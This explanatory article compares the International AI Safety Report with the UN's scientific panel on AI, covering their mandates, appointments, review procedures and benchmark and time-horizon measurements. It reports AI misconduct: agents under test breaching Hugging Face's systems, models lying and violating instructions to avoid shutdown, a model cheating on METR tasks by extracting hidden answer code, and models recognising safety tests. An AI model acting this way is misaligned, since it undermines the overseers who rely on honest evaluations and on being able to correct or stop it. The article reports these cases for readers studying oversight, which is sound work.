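# Expert-panel assessments of general-purpose AI risks and the case for international coordination

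## What the panels are and how they came about

An expert panel on artificial intelligence (AI) is a group of scientists and other specialists whom governments ask to assess the existing research on AI. The members write an evidence synthesis, a structured summary of published work that shows where researchers agree, where they disagree and where good evidence is missing. They run no experiments of their own and leave policy choices to governments. Two such panels now have international standing. One writes the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), which began at a summit in Britain in November 2023 and has the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as its chair. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), whose 40 members the United Nations General Assembly appointed in February 2026. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa of the Philippines.

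Governments wanted such panels because a few companies hold the knowledge about the most capable AI systems. The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) states that the private sector produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. The companies also design most of the safety tests for their own systems, and government experts mainly see the results a developer chooses to share. Makers of drugs and aircraft, by contrast, face standardised assessment by independent third parties.

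Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the second full Safety Report that outsiders know least about the models companies use internally, though they accept that trade secrets justify some of the non-disclosure. Many governments could make little use of fuller disclosure. The UN Panel reports that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up with the technology, and that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI.

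A panel can fix only part of this problem. Its members rely on published work, so their reports leave out whatever companies keep private. They can still offer a shared reading of the public evidence, which is most useful to governments that have no testers of their own. According to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, the co-chairs of the UN Panel described their first report as a baseline for governments everywhere, not just for the handful of countries where companies develop AI.

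### General-purpose AI and AI agents

Both panels write mainly about general-purpose AI. Bengio and colleagues (2026) define it as AI models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks, rather than being limited to one specific function or domain. A chatbot that drafts letters, writes code and answers chemistry questions is general-purpose, while a program that only looks for tumours in X-ray images is specialised. The UN Panel's definition also includes systems that people can adapt to a wide variety of tasks. Adaptability matters in borderline cases such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules. Bengio and colleagues count it as general-purpose because researchers can adapt models of this type to other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time.

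Developers train such a model instead of writing its rules by hand. The model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a strength, or "weight". When the network makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to bring later outputs closer to the target. After a very large number of repetitions, the weights hold patterns that no engineer programmed. In a model that processes images, the first layers come to detect edges, and deeper layers detect faces or objects.

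Developers first collect and clean the training data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they run the network through billions or trillions of examples, from which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour by training it further on chosen examples, rewarding answers that people prefer and, for mathematics and code, rewarding answers that are verifiably correct. Finally, they build the model into a system with an interface, content filters and web access. For example, ChatGPT is a system built around the model GPT-5.

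Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, which partly explains why so few firms do it. Following the leaders is much cheaper. In "distillation", a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and some researchers have obtained highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples. The method cannot advance the frontier because it needs an existing teacher, but it spreads abilities beyond the companies that paid to develop them.

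Much recent progress has come from work done after pre-training. "Reasoning" models generate intermediate steps before they answer, and they do better on hard problems when they have more computing power for those steps. A model's size is therefore a poorer guide to its abilities than it used to be. Developers also cannot determine those abilities by inspecting the weights, so they have to test for them. Bengio and colleagues (2026) note that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably.

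The UN Panel defines an AI agent as a system that makes its own plans and carries them out in pursuit of a goal, using whatever tools it has. In practice, it is a general-purpose model with extra software, known as scaffolding, that gives it a memory, a web browser and control of a computer. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the model drafts a plan, uses a tool, revises the plan based on the result and continues, with little human supervision. One agent, Manus AI, can search the web, develop software and make purchases online. Unlike a chatbot, whose mistakes stay on the screen until a person acts on them, an agent can place an order or delete a file by mistake. Bengio and colleagues say agents pose a heightened risk because people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm.

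The UN Panel defines AI systems in general as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected that this wording leaves out the people who design and train the systems. He saw the omission as the latest step in a trend across several policy definitions since 2019, including those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the EU's AI Act. The objection is fairer as a criticism of the definition than of the whole report. The Panel states plainly that private firms make the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, and Salvaggio himself quotes with approval its finding that design and deployment decisions are the primary drivers of harm. The wording still matters because lawmakers tend to borrow definitions more readily than findings.

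### Two lines of reports

The Safety Report is the older of the two projects. According to the UK government, 30 nations agreed at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI through an independent international report. An interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), appeared six months later, in time for the next summit in Seoul, with contributions from 75 experts. It was already limited to general-purpose AI, because that kind of AI had advanced particularly fast and research on it was "not yet settled science". The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. It was written by 96 experts, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD.

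That edition was partly out of date before it was published. The writers stopped work on 5 December 2024, and in the following weeks OpenAI shared test results for a new model, o3, which did better than any earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. One result was a breakthrough that Bengio said he had until recently thought out of reach. He added a note at the front asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments.

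The remedy was to publish more often. In the first "Key Update", Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, explained that the field can change significantly within months, sometimes weeks, and that a single yearly publication could not keep pace. In Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, they gave the example of reasoning models, which were a recent development with uncertain implications in January 2025 but had millions of daily users by October. PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) dates the two updates to 15 October and 25 November. The first covered capabilities and their implications for risk, and the second covered technical safeguards and risk management. The second full report, produced with guidance from over 100 experts, came out in February 2026, ahead of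 a summit in India. It drew on evidence published before December 2025, about two months before its release.

The UN Panel grew out of the work of an advisory body that Secretary-General António Guterres had set up. In September 2024, as The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024) reported, this body called for a group of scientific experts on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose assessments are the standard reference on climate science. Minkara (2026), of the UN's information centre in Washington, writes that the body's members had spent nearly a year mapping the gaps in international discussions of AI and had concluded that those discussions needed a scientific basis. The General Assembly created the UN Panel on 26 August 2025 by resolution 79/325, which also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the forum to which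 the Panel presents its annual reports. The Panel's 40 members serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029.

Minkara expected the Panel to bring its first annual report to the opening Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. The members first met in March, which left them about three months, and they called the result preliminary. They released it on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue opened. In its press release that day, the UN Panel promised a first comprehensive report for 2027 and described the Preliminary Report as the "first global, independent scientific assessment" of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. A second Global Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. The first full Safety Report had appeared 17 months before the Preliminary Report, so the description is accurate only if "global" means mandated by the whole UN membership, or if the emphasis is on opportunities, which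 the Safety Report does not try to assess in full.

The Panel can issue thematic briefs between annual reports. It published the first, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. The brief was about a breach earlier that year in which AI agents under test at OpenAI got into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel described a governance challenge that is moving from AI models to AI agents. Twenty months earlier, in the first full Safety Report, Bengio had still presented agents chiefly as something many companies were now investing in.

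### Kinds of risk and the division of scope

Since the interim version of 2024, the Safety Report's writers have sorted risks into three groups. Malicious use covers people who set out to do harm with AI, for instance through fraud, cyberattacks or help with a biological weapon. Malfunctions are failures of the systems themselves, from false information to an AI system that nobody can control. Systemic risks result from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy, such as the loss of jobs. (The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.) The topics under each heading changed between the two full editions:

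| Kind of risk | Safety Report 2025 | Safety Report 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability; bias; loss of control | Reliability; loss of control |
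| Systemic risks | Labour market; global divide in AI research and development; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; human autonomy |

The classification groups risks by cause rather than by harm. Judged by its effects, the Hugging Face breach was a cyberattack, and cyberattacks are listed under malicious use. But the UN Panel notes that no human directed the individual steps, so the breach counts as a malfunction when sorted by cause. Sorting this way is useful in practice because police work and sanctions may deter a criminal but do nothing about a flaw in training. The drawback is that one capability, in this case the ability to break into computers, appears under two headings.

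The 2026 edition no longer covers bias, privacy, copyright or the environment because Bengio and colleagues (2026) narrowed its scope, after consultation, to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They reasoned that a careful synthesis is most useful at the frontier, where scientific understanding is thinnest, and that a narrower report would complement the work of the UN Panel. Some of the risks labelled "emerging" already cause documented harm. The questions about bias and privacy that the report left out were still unsettled among researchers.

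The UN Panel has a wider mandate, which covers the opportunities and impacts of AI as well as its risks. It divides its findings into seven domains: the science of AI; applications in areas such as health and education; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture and child safety; and governance. The Panel discusses bias and privacy under human rights, as questions of discrimination and surveillance. On the environment, it lists energy and water use, emissions, minerals and electronic waste, and finds that nobody yet measures them in a standard way. It touches on copyright when it calls for legal clarity on training data as a condition for attracting private investment. Resolution 79/325 confines the Panel to the non-military domain, so it leaves out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse.

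The two panels' work overlaps more than their formal division of labour suggests. Loss of control is a central topic of the 2026 Safety Report, and the UN Panel chose it for its first brief. Besides Bengio, the two bodies share Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, who sit on the UN Panel and advised on the 2026 Safety Report. The UN Panel also cites that report for several important points, including the observation that assurance of safety largely depends on the goodwill of developers. Agreement between the panels is therefore weaker evidence for governments than agreement between two independent assessments would be.

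## How a panel is appointed, drafts its report and settles disagreement

How far a government can rely on a panel's findings depends partly on who chose the experts and who could change their text. For the Safety Report, a chair and his writers control the text, and governments contribute advisers. At the UN, governments appoint the members but have no formal say over what they write. Both designs protect the experts from political editing but do less to show outsiders how the experts reached their conclusions.

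### Choosing the experts

The British government chose Bengio to lead the Safety Report in 2023. For the 2026 edition he headed a writing team of more than 30 people, mostly from universities, research institutes and non-profit organisations. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated representatives to a separate Expert Advisory Panel. Bengio and colleagues list China, India and Saudi Arabia among them, but not the United States. The report also has 24 senior advisers, whose views of the risks differ widely. For example, Geoffrey Hinton has warned that AI could lead to human extinction, while Arvind Narayanan is sceptical of such predictions.

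The Secretary-General issues an open call for the UN Panel with published criteria and draws up a list of 40 names, and the General Assembly appoints the members. These rules come from the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the text of resolution 79/325, which the Assembly adopted without a vote. Member states may nominate people, and the Secretary-General must give their nominations "due consideration". UN employees cannot serve, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so once appointed.

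Secretary-General António Guterres chose from more than 2,600 candidates (Euronews, 2026), or about 65 per seat. He described the review of candidates as independent. The Inquirer named the reviewers as the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. All three belong to the UN system, and the digital office is part of the Secretary-General's Secretariat, so the review was independent of governments and companies but not of the UN. The United States, which opposed the Panel, called the selection "nontransparent".

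Ukraine had a narrower objection, to the expert nominated by Russia. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that Ukraine's representative supported the Panel but expressed "serious reservations" about this expert, citing a management post at a state-owned bank and a potential conflict of interest. The resolution has no procedure for challenging an individual nominee. Ukraine abstained, and the expert joined the Panel.

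The limit on nationalities spreads the 40 seats across 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two each. American and Chinese institutions produce most of the notable AI models, but American and Chinese nationals hold only four of the seats. This spread gives the Panel a stronger claim than the Safety Report to speak to the whole UN membership.

A member's nationality is a poor guide to their professional ties, however. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* reports that the French member is a senior director at Google DeepMind and the Ethiopian member a principal research scientist at Microsoft. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, counted four members whose main job is at a large American technology company. The cap on shared employers limits any one company to two seats but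 does not limit the number held by the industry as a whole.

### Writing, review and the last word

The Safety Report's writers send early drafts to outside specialists in each subject, then send a consolidated draft to the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society. The writing team, chapter leads, lead writers and chair consider the comments and incorporate them "where appropriate". No reviewer can insist on a change. The government nominees give "technical feedback only", the writers jointly have full discretion over the content, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the report.

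Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their staff can correct mistakes about systems that outsiders know little about, but they can also press for gentler wording, and the report does not show which of their comments the writers accepted. The review was also not entirely external, because five of the civil society organisations that reviewed the draft employ people who helped to write it: the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, SaferAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Alan Turing Institute and the Carnegie Endowment.

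Britain also supplies much of the administration. Nine of the 14 listed secretariat staff work for the UK AI Security Institute and five for Mila. The British Crown owns the copyright.

The UN Panel had to develop its procedures while already operating. Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains that governments could not agree on detailed operating principles and settled for a vague resolution. Developing countries wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominating experts. Global North countries opposed any channel for government influence. The co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs therefore had to set the rules themselves.

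In the three months they had, members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. In its account of the process, the panel mentions no outside review and describes the report as a foundation for wider consultation with external experts. According to Oweke, thematic briefs get even less scrutiny.

Legally, the members are UN "experts on mission", who promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting and answered to the Panel on matters of substance. However, the UN's digital office coordinates the secretariat as a whole, although Oweke reports that member states did not want to place it there. The office had already helped to review the candidates.

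### The climate panel and the EU's scientific panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives governments far more power. They help define the questions, then review the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Scientists still assess the evidence and write the underlying report. The method's main attraction is that governments find it hard to disown a result when they have approved every line. But it is slow and makes the panel somewhat less independent. Oweke puts the climate panel's cycle at six to seven years and notes that approval has become harder as climate politics has grown more bitter.

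The climate panel's cycle is too long for AI. Work on a report finished in 2026 would have begun in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. But the need for speed is only partly an argument against government approval, since governments could in principle approve a short summary in days.

Unlike the two international panels, the EU's scientific panel directly advises a regulator with legal powers, the European Commission. Under the AI Act, the Commission selects the panel's experts, who must be independent of AI providers and publish declarations of interests. The experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission may then demand documents or evaluate the model, but it does not have to act.

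| | Safety Report | UN Panel | Climate panel | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role of governments | Nominate advisers | Appoint members | Set questions, review drafts, approve summary | Commission selects experts |
| Last word | Chair and writers | The 40 members | Governments, on the summary | Commission, on whether to act |
| Usual pace | Yearly, with updates | Yearly, with briefs | Six to seven years | Alerts when a risk appears |
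| Main weakness | Governments can ignore it | Few published procedures | Slow and open to political pressure | Covers only the EU |

### One claim on its way to the summary

A panel's readers mostly see its executive summary, so it matters whether caveats are kept there. On political persuasion, for example, the UN Panel cites two experimental studies from 2025, by Hackenburg and colleagues in *Science* and by Lin and colleagues in *Nature*, on how conversations with AI change people's political views. In a box on elections, the Panel reports that one model optimised for persuasion shifted opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points. It specifies that this happened "in laboratory settings" and adds that greater persuasiveness seems to come with lower accuracy.

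In the same chapter's list of key points, the Panel makes the stronger claim that small open models can make AI-driven influence available at scale to "virtually anyone", without mentioning the laboratory setting. In the executive summary, the Panel writes that AI makes persuasive content easier to produce and target, "contributing to a gradual erosion of information integrity". An experiment on attitudes after a conversation cannot by itself establish this claim about society. The summary has no reference numbers, so readers cannot easily find out what else supports the claim. The drafts and members' comments that might explain the change are not public.

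Bengio and colleagues handled the same subject more carefully. Their executive summary opens its passage on manipulation with the words "In experimental settings".

The UN Panel's executive summary does not always have fewer caveats than the body of its report. The summary specifies that AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid shutdown "in laboratory settings", while a passage in the body on models lying and cheating to avoid shutdown omits the qualification. The inconsistency looks more like uneven editing under a tight deadline than a deliberate attempt to alarm.

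A caveat in one panel's report can also be missing from another's. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence dilemma, in which governments that act too early may entrench ineffective measures and governments that wait may leave society exposed. The UN Panel's executive summary mentions only the danger of waiting. The governance chapter does mention deciding with "insufficient scientific grounding", but a minister who reads only the summary would see a stronger case for early action than the original dilemma supports.

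The Sociable's *AI erodes information integrity, weakens shared reality required for public trust* alleges a more obvious error. It quotes the UN report as stating that deepfakes "heavily influenced" elections, with a link to a Brennan Center article that found no quantifiable impact on any result. The Panel's own box on elections is much more cautious and notes that experts dispute how much AI interfered.

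The climate panel partly addresses such slips by attaching a confidence level to the main statements in its summary and pointing to the sections behind them. It also gives fixed meanings to words such as "likely", which means a probability of at least 66%.

### Recording disagreement

The UN Panel presents its report as a "broad consensus" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably meaning "unanimous"). This standard of agreement let 40 people from very different fields finish a report in three months, but it also prevents readers from knowing whether all 40 members or a bare majority supported a given sentence.

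The Panel records disagreement among researchers. It notes that forecasts of AI's effect on productivity diverge because economists make different assumptions, and that current research allows no clear conclusion about jobs. But it leaves out disagreement among its own members. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, complained of a "smoothed broad consensus". They want the Panel to publish how it defines consensus, treats minority positions and makes decisions when members disagree.

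The Safety Report has a similar disclaimer, which says that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments that supported it. But Bengio is responsible if a passage is wrong, whereas responsibility at the UN is shared by 40 people who may each have disagreed with the passage.

Publishing dissent also has drawbacks. Members may speak less freely if their home governments can see how they argued, and a lobbyist can use one member's dissent to make the field look divided. Publishing minority views anonymously, with the evidence for each, would avoid much of the first problem.

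### What the mandates leave out

Neither panel may recommend a particular policy. The climate panel works under the same rule, which helps governments with opposing politics accept a common set of facts. But the rule also leaves policymakers without the comparison they often need most. The UN Panel, for instance, sets out the trade-offs between proprietary and open-weight models in a table, but does not say at what capability level a developer should stop releasing weights, or who should decide.

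In practice the line is blurred. The Panel calls a move from content moderation to system architecture the "most urgent governance shift required". It describes a UN-based platform as a promising place for dialogue between developers, states and scientists, and suggests that the Secretary-General's proposed Global Fund on AI may help poorer countries. These statements are mild, but they favour the UN, which houses the Panel. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* calls the fund the Panel's "proposed response" and criticises it as inadequate. Salvaggio goes further, arguing that the attempt at neutrality is itself political.

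The ban on military subjects comes from the preamble to resolution 79/325. The boundary is awkward because an AI agent that finds flaws in software works in much the same way for a criminal as for an army, yet the Panel may assess only the criminal use. The Safety Report has no chapter on military use either, though it does discuss cyber operations by groups associated with states.

### Shared members, funders and openness

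The UN Panel shares Bengio and two other experts with the Safety Report, and cites that report for the evidence dilemma and the weakness of current governance instruments. Because the Safety Report is itself a synthesis, a reader who wants the original evidence on these points has to go through two layers of summary.

The Panel had three months to write, so it could not have reviewed the whole field from scratch, and ignoring the most thorough existing review would have been odd. Still, citing the underlying studies directly would have made the claims easier to check. The reference list also includes work by several of the Panel's own members, among them Bengio, Bernhard Schölkopf, Sonia Livingstone and Bilal Mateen. This is normal when a panel recruits leading researchers, but it gives members some influence over which evidence counts.

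Tucker and colleagues suspect a similar effect on the choice of topics. They argue that the report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk, in line with the research interests of some prominent members, and covers the everyday harms of existing systems less thoroughly. This criticism is only partly fair, because the report has long passages on human rights, languages and child safety. Their criticism of the method is stronger, because the Panel writes that it focuses on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks but doesn't explain how it chose them.

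Bengio has a professional interest of his own. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists him as co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI. This does not make his judgement wrong, and his views on loss of control are well known, but readers should be able to look up such interests for all 40 members.

They cannot do so at present. Resolution 79/325 requires members to disclose their interests, but it does not require anyone to publish the disclosures and has no rule on when a member must step aside. The resolution is stricter about donations, which it encourages but requires to be public. The Panel lists the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as its donors. Tucker and colleagues object that the Panel gives no amounts or conditions and does not separate money from help in kind.

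On 25 September 2026, Byline Times published *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), which reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies whose systems it assesses. The UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. A tie to a company's funder is weaker than a tie to the company, and it does not show that anyone altered a finding. But without published declarations of interest, the Panel has little evidence to counter the suspicion.

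In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (October 2026), Tucker, Dignum and Ericson named the Panel's "structural opacity" as one of four problems with its first thematic brief. They also asked why the Panel had chosen to study the Hugging Face breach rather than another incident. The larger group had said in July that the missing information was "not evidence of capture". Dignum also disclosed having served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel.

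The July article describes three ways other scientific bodies manage interests: a searchable public database of members' declarations at the European Medicines Agency, disclosure ahead of meetings and reports at the World Health Organization, and confidential declarations reviewed by a standing committee at the climate panel. Tucker and colleagues prefer full publication, along with a conflict-of-interest committee, pooled funding and a clear separation between the Panel's scientific work and its secretariat.

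The Panel could publish its methods and records of its deliberations without anyone's permission. Changes to its funding and secretariat depend on the member states and the UN Secretariat. The General Assembly can reconsider the Panel's terms when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027.

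## How panels measure what AI can do and forecast its progress

A panel's findings depend partly on the measurements its writers cite. Both panels rely on results from companies, universities, non-profit testers and government institutes, mostly benchmark scores, time horizons and comparisons with human experts. The 2026 Safety Report adds forecasts and scenarios for the years up to 2030.

### Benchmarks

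A benchmark is a standardised test for comparing AI models. Its makers write tasks with known answers, and testers report the share each model gets right. The UN Panel uses three benchmarks to show how quickly the best models have improved. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions designed to be hard for general-purpose models. GPQA Diamond covers PhD-level science, and FrontierMath covers mathematical reasoning.

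| Benchmark | Earlier top score | Top score in the UN report |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% | 45%, 16 months later |
| GPQA Diamond | 36% in 2023 | About 95% |
| FrontierMath (tiers 1–3) | 19% in January 2025 | 88% in 2026 |

Once the best models score about 95%, as on GPQA Diamond, a test can hardly separate a very capable model from an even better one. Researchers then have to write a harder test, and they cannot compare its scores directly with the old ones. The research organisation Epoch AI addresses this problem by combining about 40 benchmarks into a single index. The UN Panel's chart of this index shows the leading score rising by 8.1 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year since. The index is good for detecting a change of pace, but a minister cannot tell from a 15-point rise which new tasks a model can do.

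Scores can also be too high because a model has seen the answers. Public benchmark questions and solutions circulate online and can end up in the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that most developers neither track nor disclose this "data contamination". Test makers increasingly keep their questions private, which protects the test but makes it harder for outsiders to check its quality.

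A low score can also mislead, because results depend on how well testers word the question and on how much computing power the model may use before it answers. Benchmarks are therefore better at showing that a model can do something than that it cannot, and Bengio and colleagues accept that nobody can use them to rule out a dangerous ability with high confidence. This is a problem for governments, which often want to know whether a model lacks such an ability, such as being able to help a novice make a weapon.

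### Time horizons

It is hard to know from a percentage how much work a model could take over. The time horizon deals with this by expressing ability in human working time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, developed the measure and describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it then takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, so a single slow attempt counts for less than in an ordinary average.)

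An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR plots the agent's success against the time each task takes humans and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

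The length of task that AI systems can complete depends heavily on the success rate required. Bengio and colleagues report that the best systems of 2025 could complete tasks of just over two hours with 50% success, but only 25-minute tasks with 80% success. In their list of key developments, they write that agents can "reliably" complete some tasks of about half an hour, which is the 80% figure rounded up. As they acknowledge elsewhere in the report, an agent that fails one time in five is not reliable by the standards of most workplaces.

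Horizons have grown exponentially, so a simple formula describes their growth:

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

Here H0 is the starting horizon, t is the number of months elapsed and d is the doubling time in months. The 2026 Safety Report gives a doubling time of about seven months for the 80% horizon. At that rate, a 30-minute horizon grows to 30 × 2^(12/7), or about 98 minutes, in a year. If d is four months, it grows to 30 × 2^(12/4), or 240 minutes.

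The gap between the two trends widens with time. Seven doublings raise the task length from half an hour to 64 hours, or eight working days. If the length doubles every seven months, that takes 49 months, so an agent at half an hour at the end of 2025 would reach this level in early 2030. If it doubles every four months, that takes 28 months, and the agent would reach it in spring 2028. Bengio and colleagues project tasks lasting several days by 2030, which fits the slower trend.

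The UN Panel's executive summary gives a doubling time of four to seven months without naming a success rate. The Panel's chart shows a doubling time of 6.6 months before October 2024 and 4.6 months since. Leaving out the success rate matters less for a doubling time than for a task length, because METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% success.

More recent figures are at the fast end of the range or beyond it. In early 2026 a forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. By November the slowdown had not come. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR's new figures show a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is again tenfold growth a year. The best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

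That week is better compared with two hours than with the Safety Report's half hour, because METR's headline figure is usually the 50% horizon. Using the half hour would wrongly suggest that the horizon had grown 80-fold. METR's result for GPT-5, posted in August 2025, was 2 hours 17 minutes. Doubling every 3.6 months, that horizon would reach about 41 hours after 15 months, which is consistent with a 50% horizon of one working week.

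Even the right comparison can exaggerate what agents could do in an office. METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check. The people it times have no background knowledge of the project, so they resemble new hires more than experienced employees, who would often be faster. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using an automatic check. The exponential trend also appeared in other fields, but at different levels.

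METR's tests are also running out of hard tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the suite's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When it revised the suite in January, METR (2026) noted how much the results depend on the choice of tasks. The November revision added much longer tasks. Even so, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's results that month in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, they concluded that the capabilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

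Cheating can distort the figure even more than a shortage of tasks. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement, so a panel that quoted only one would make the measurement look more precise than it is.

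When tests no longer give a clear answer, evaluators rely on other evidence. METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR still judged, based partly on earlier trends and information from Anthropic, that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) relied on one demanding task, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it. These methods are reasonable when test results are unclear, but they give the developer more influence over the evidence.

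### Comparisons with human experts

A time horizon uses people only to set the scale, but other studies compare people and AI systems directly. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems, found that AI was matching or surpassing human experts in a growing number of domains. Bengio and colleagues cite diagnostic studies in which AI systems were more accurate than doctors, though only in specific simulated settings.

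On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks from AI development, AI agents beat human researchers when both had two hours per task but had lower success rates when both had eight. Either result alone could mislead readers about whether AI can replace researchers. The UN Panel reports both and adds that models have improved since, so the results show the least that current agents can do.

Most companies care more about whether AI helps their staff than whether it outperforms them. The evidence that it helps is mixed. Bengio and colleagues cite some studies in which programmers with AI assistants finished certain tasks 20–30% faster, but also one in which AI slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks, although they believed it was making them faster. Surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them are therefore weak evidence. A model's accuracy when working alone is also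 a poor guide to how well a person will do with its help.

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between a system's performance in tests before release and its usefulness or risk in practice. Hong (2026) found such a gap in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six models in late 2026 on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, including the two at the top of its capability index. One research organisation's work is a narrow sample, but the result is useful because it covers the models that score highest on benchmarks.

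Benchmark gains can reflect real skill despite this gap. In one study Bengio and colleagues describe, an agent wrote working code, but people still had to do a lot of work on its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. The agent had the skill the benchmark measures but lacked others the job requires. This is only partly reassuring about risks, because a criminal may be satisfied with code that works.

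### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, puts this in doubt. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a model AISI had tested before release often considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) described similar findings for two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

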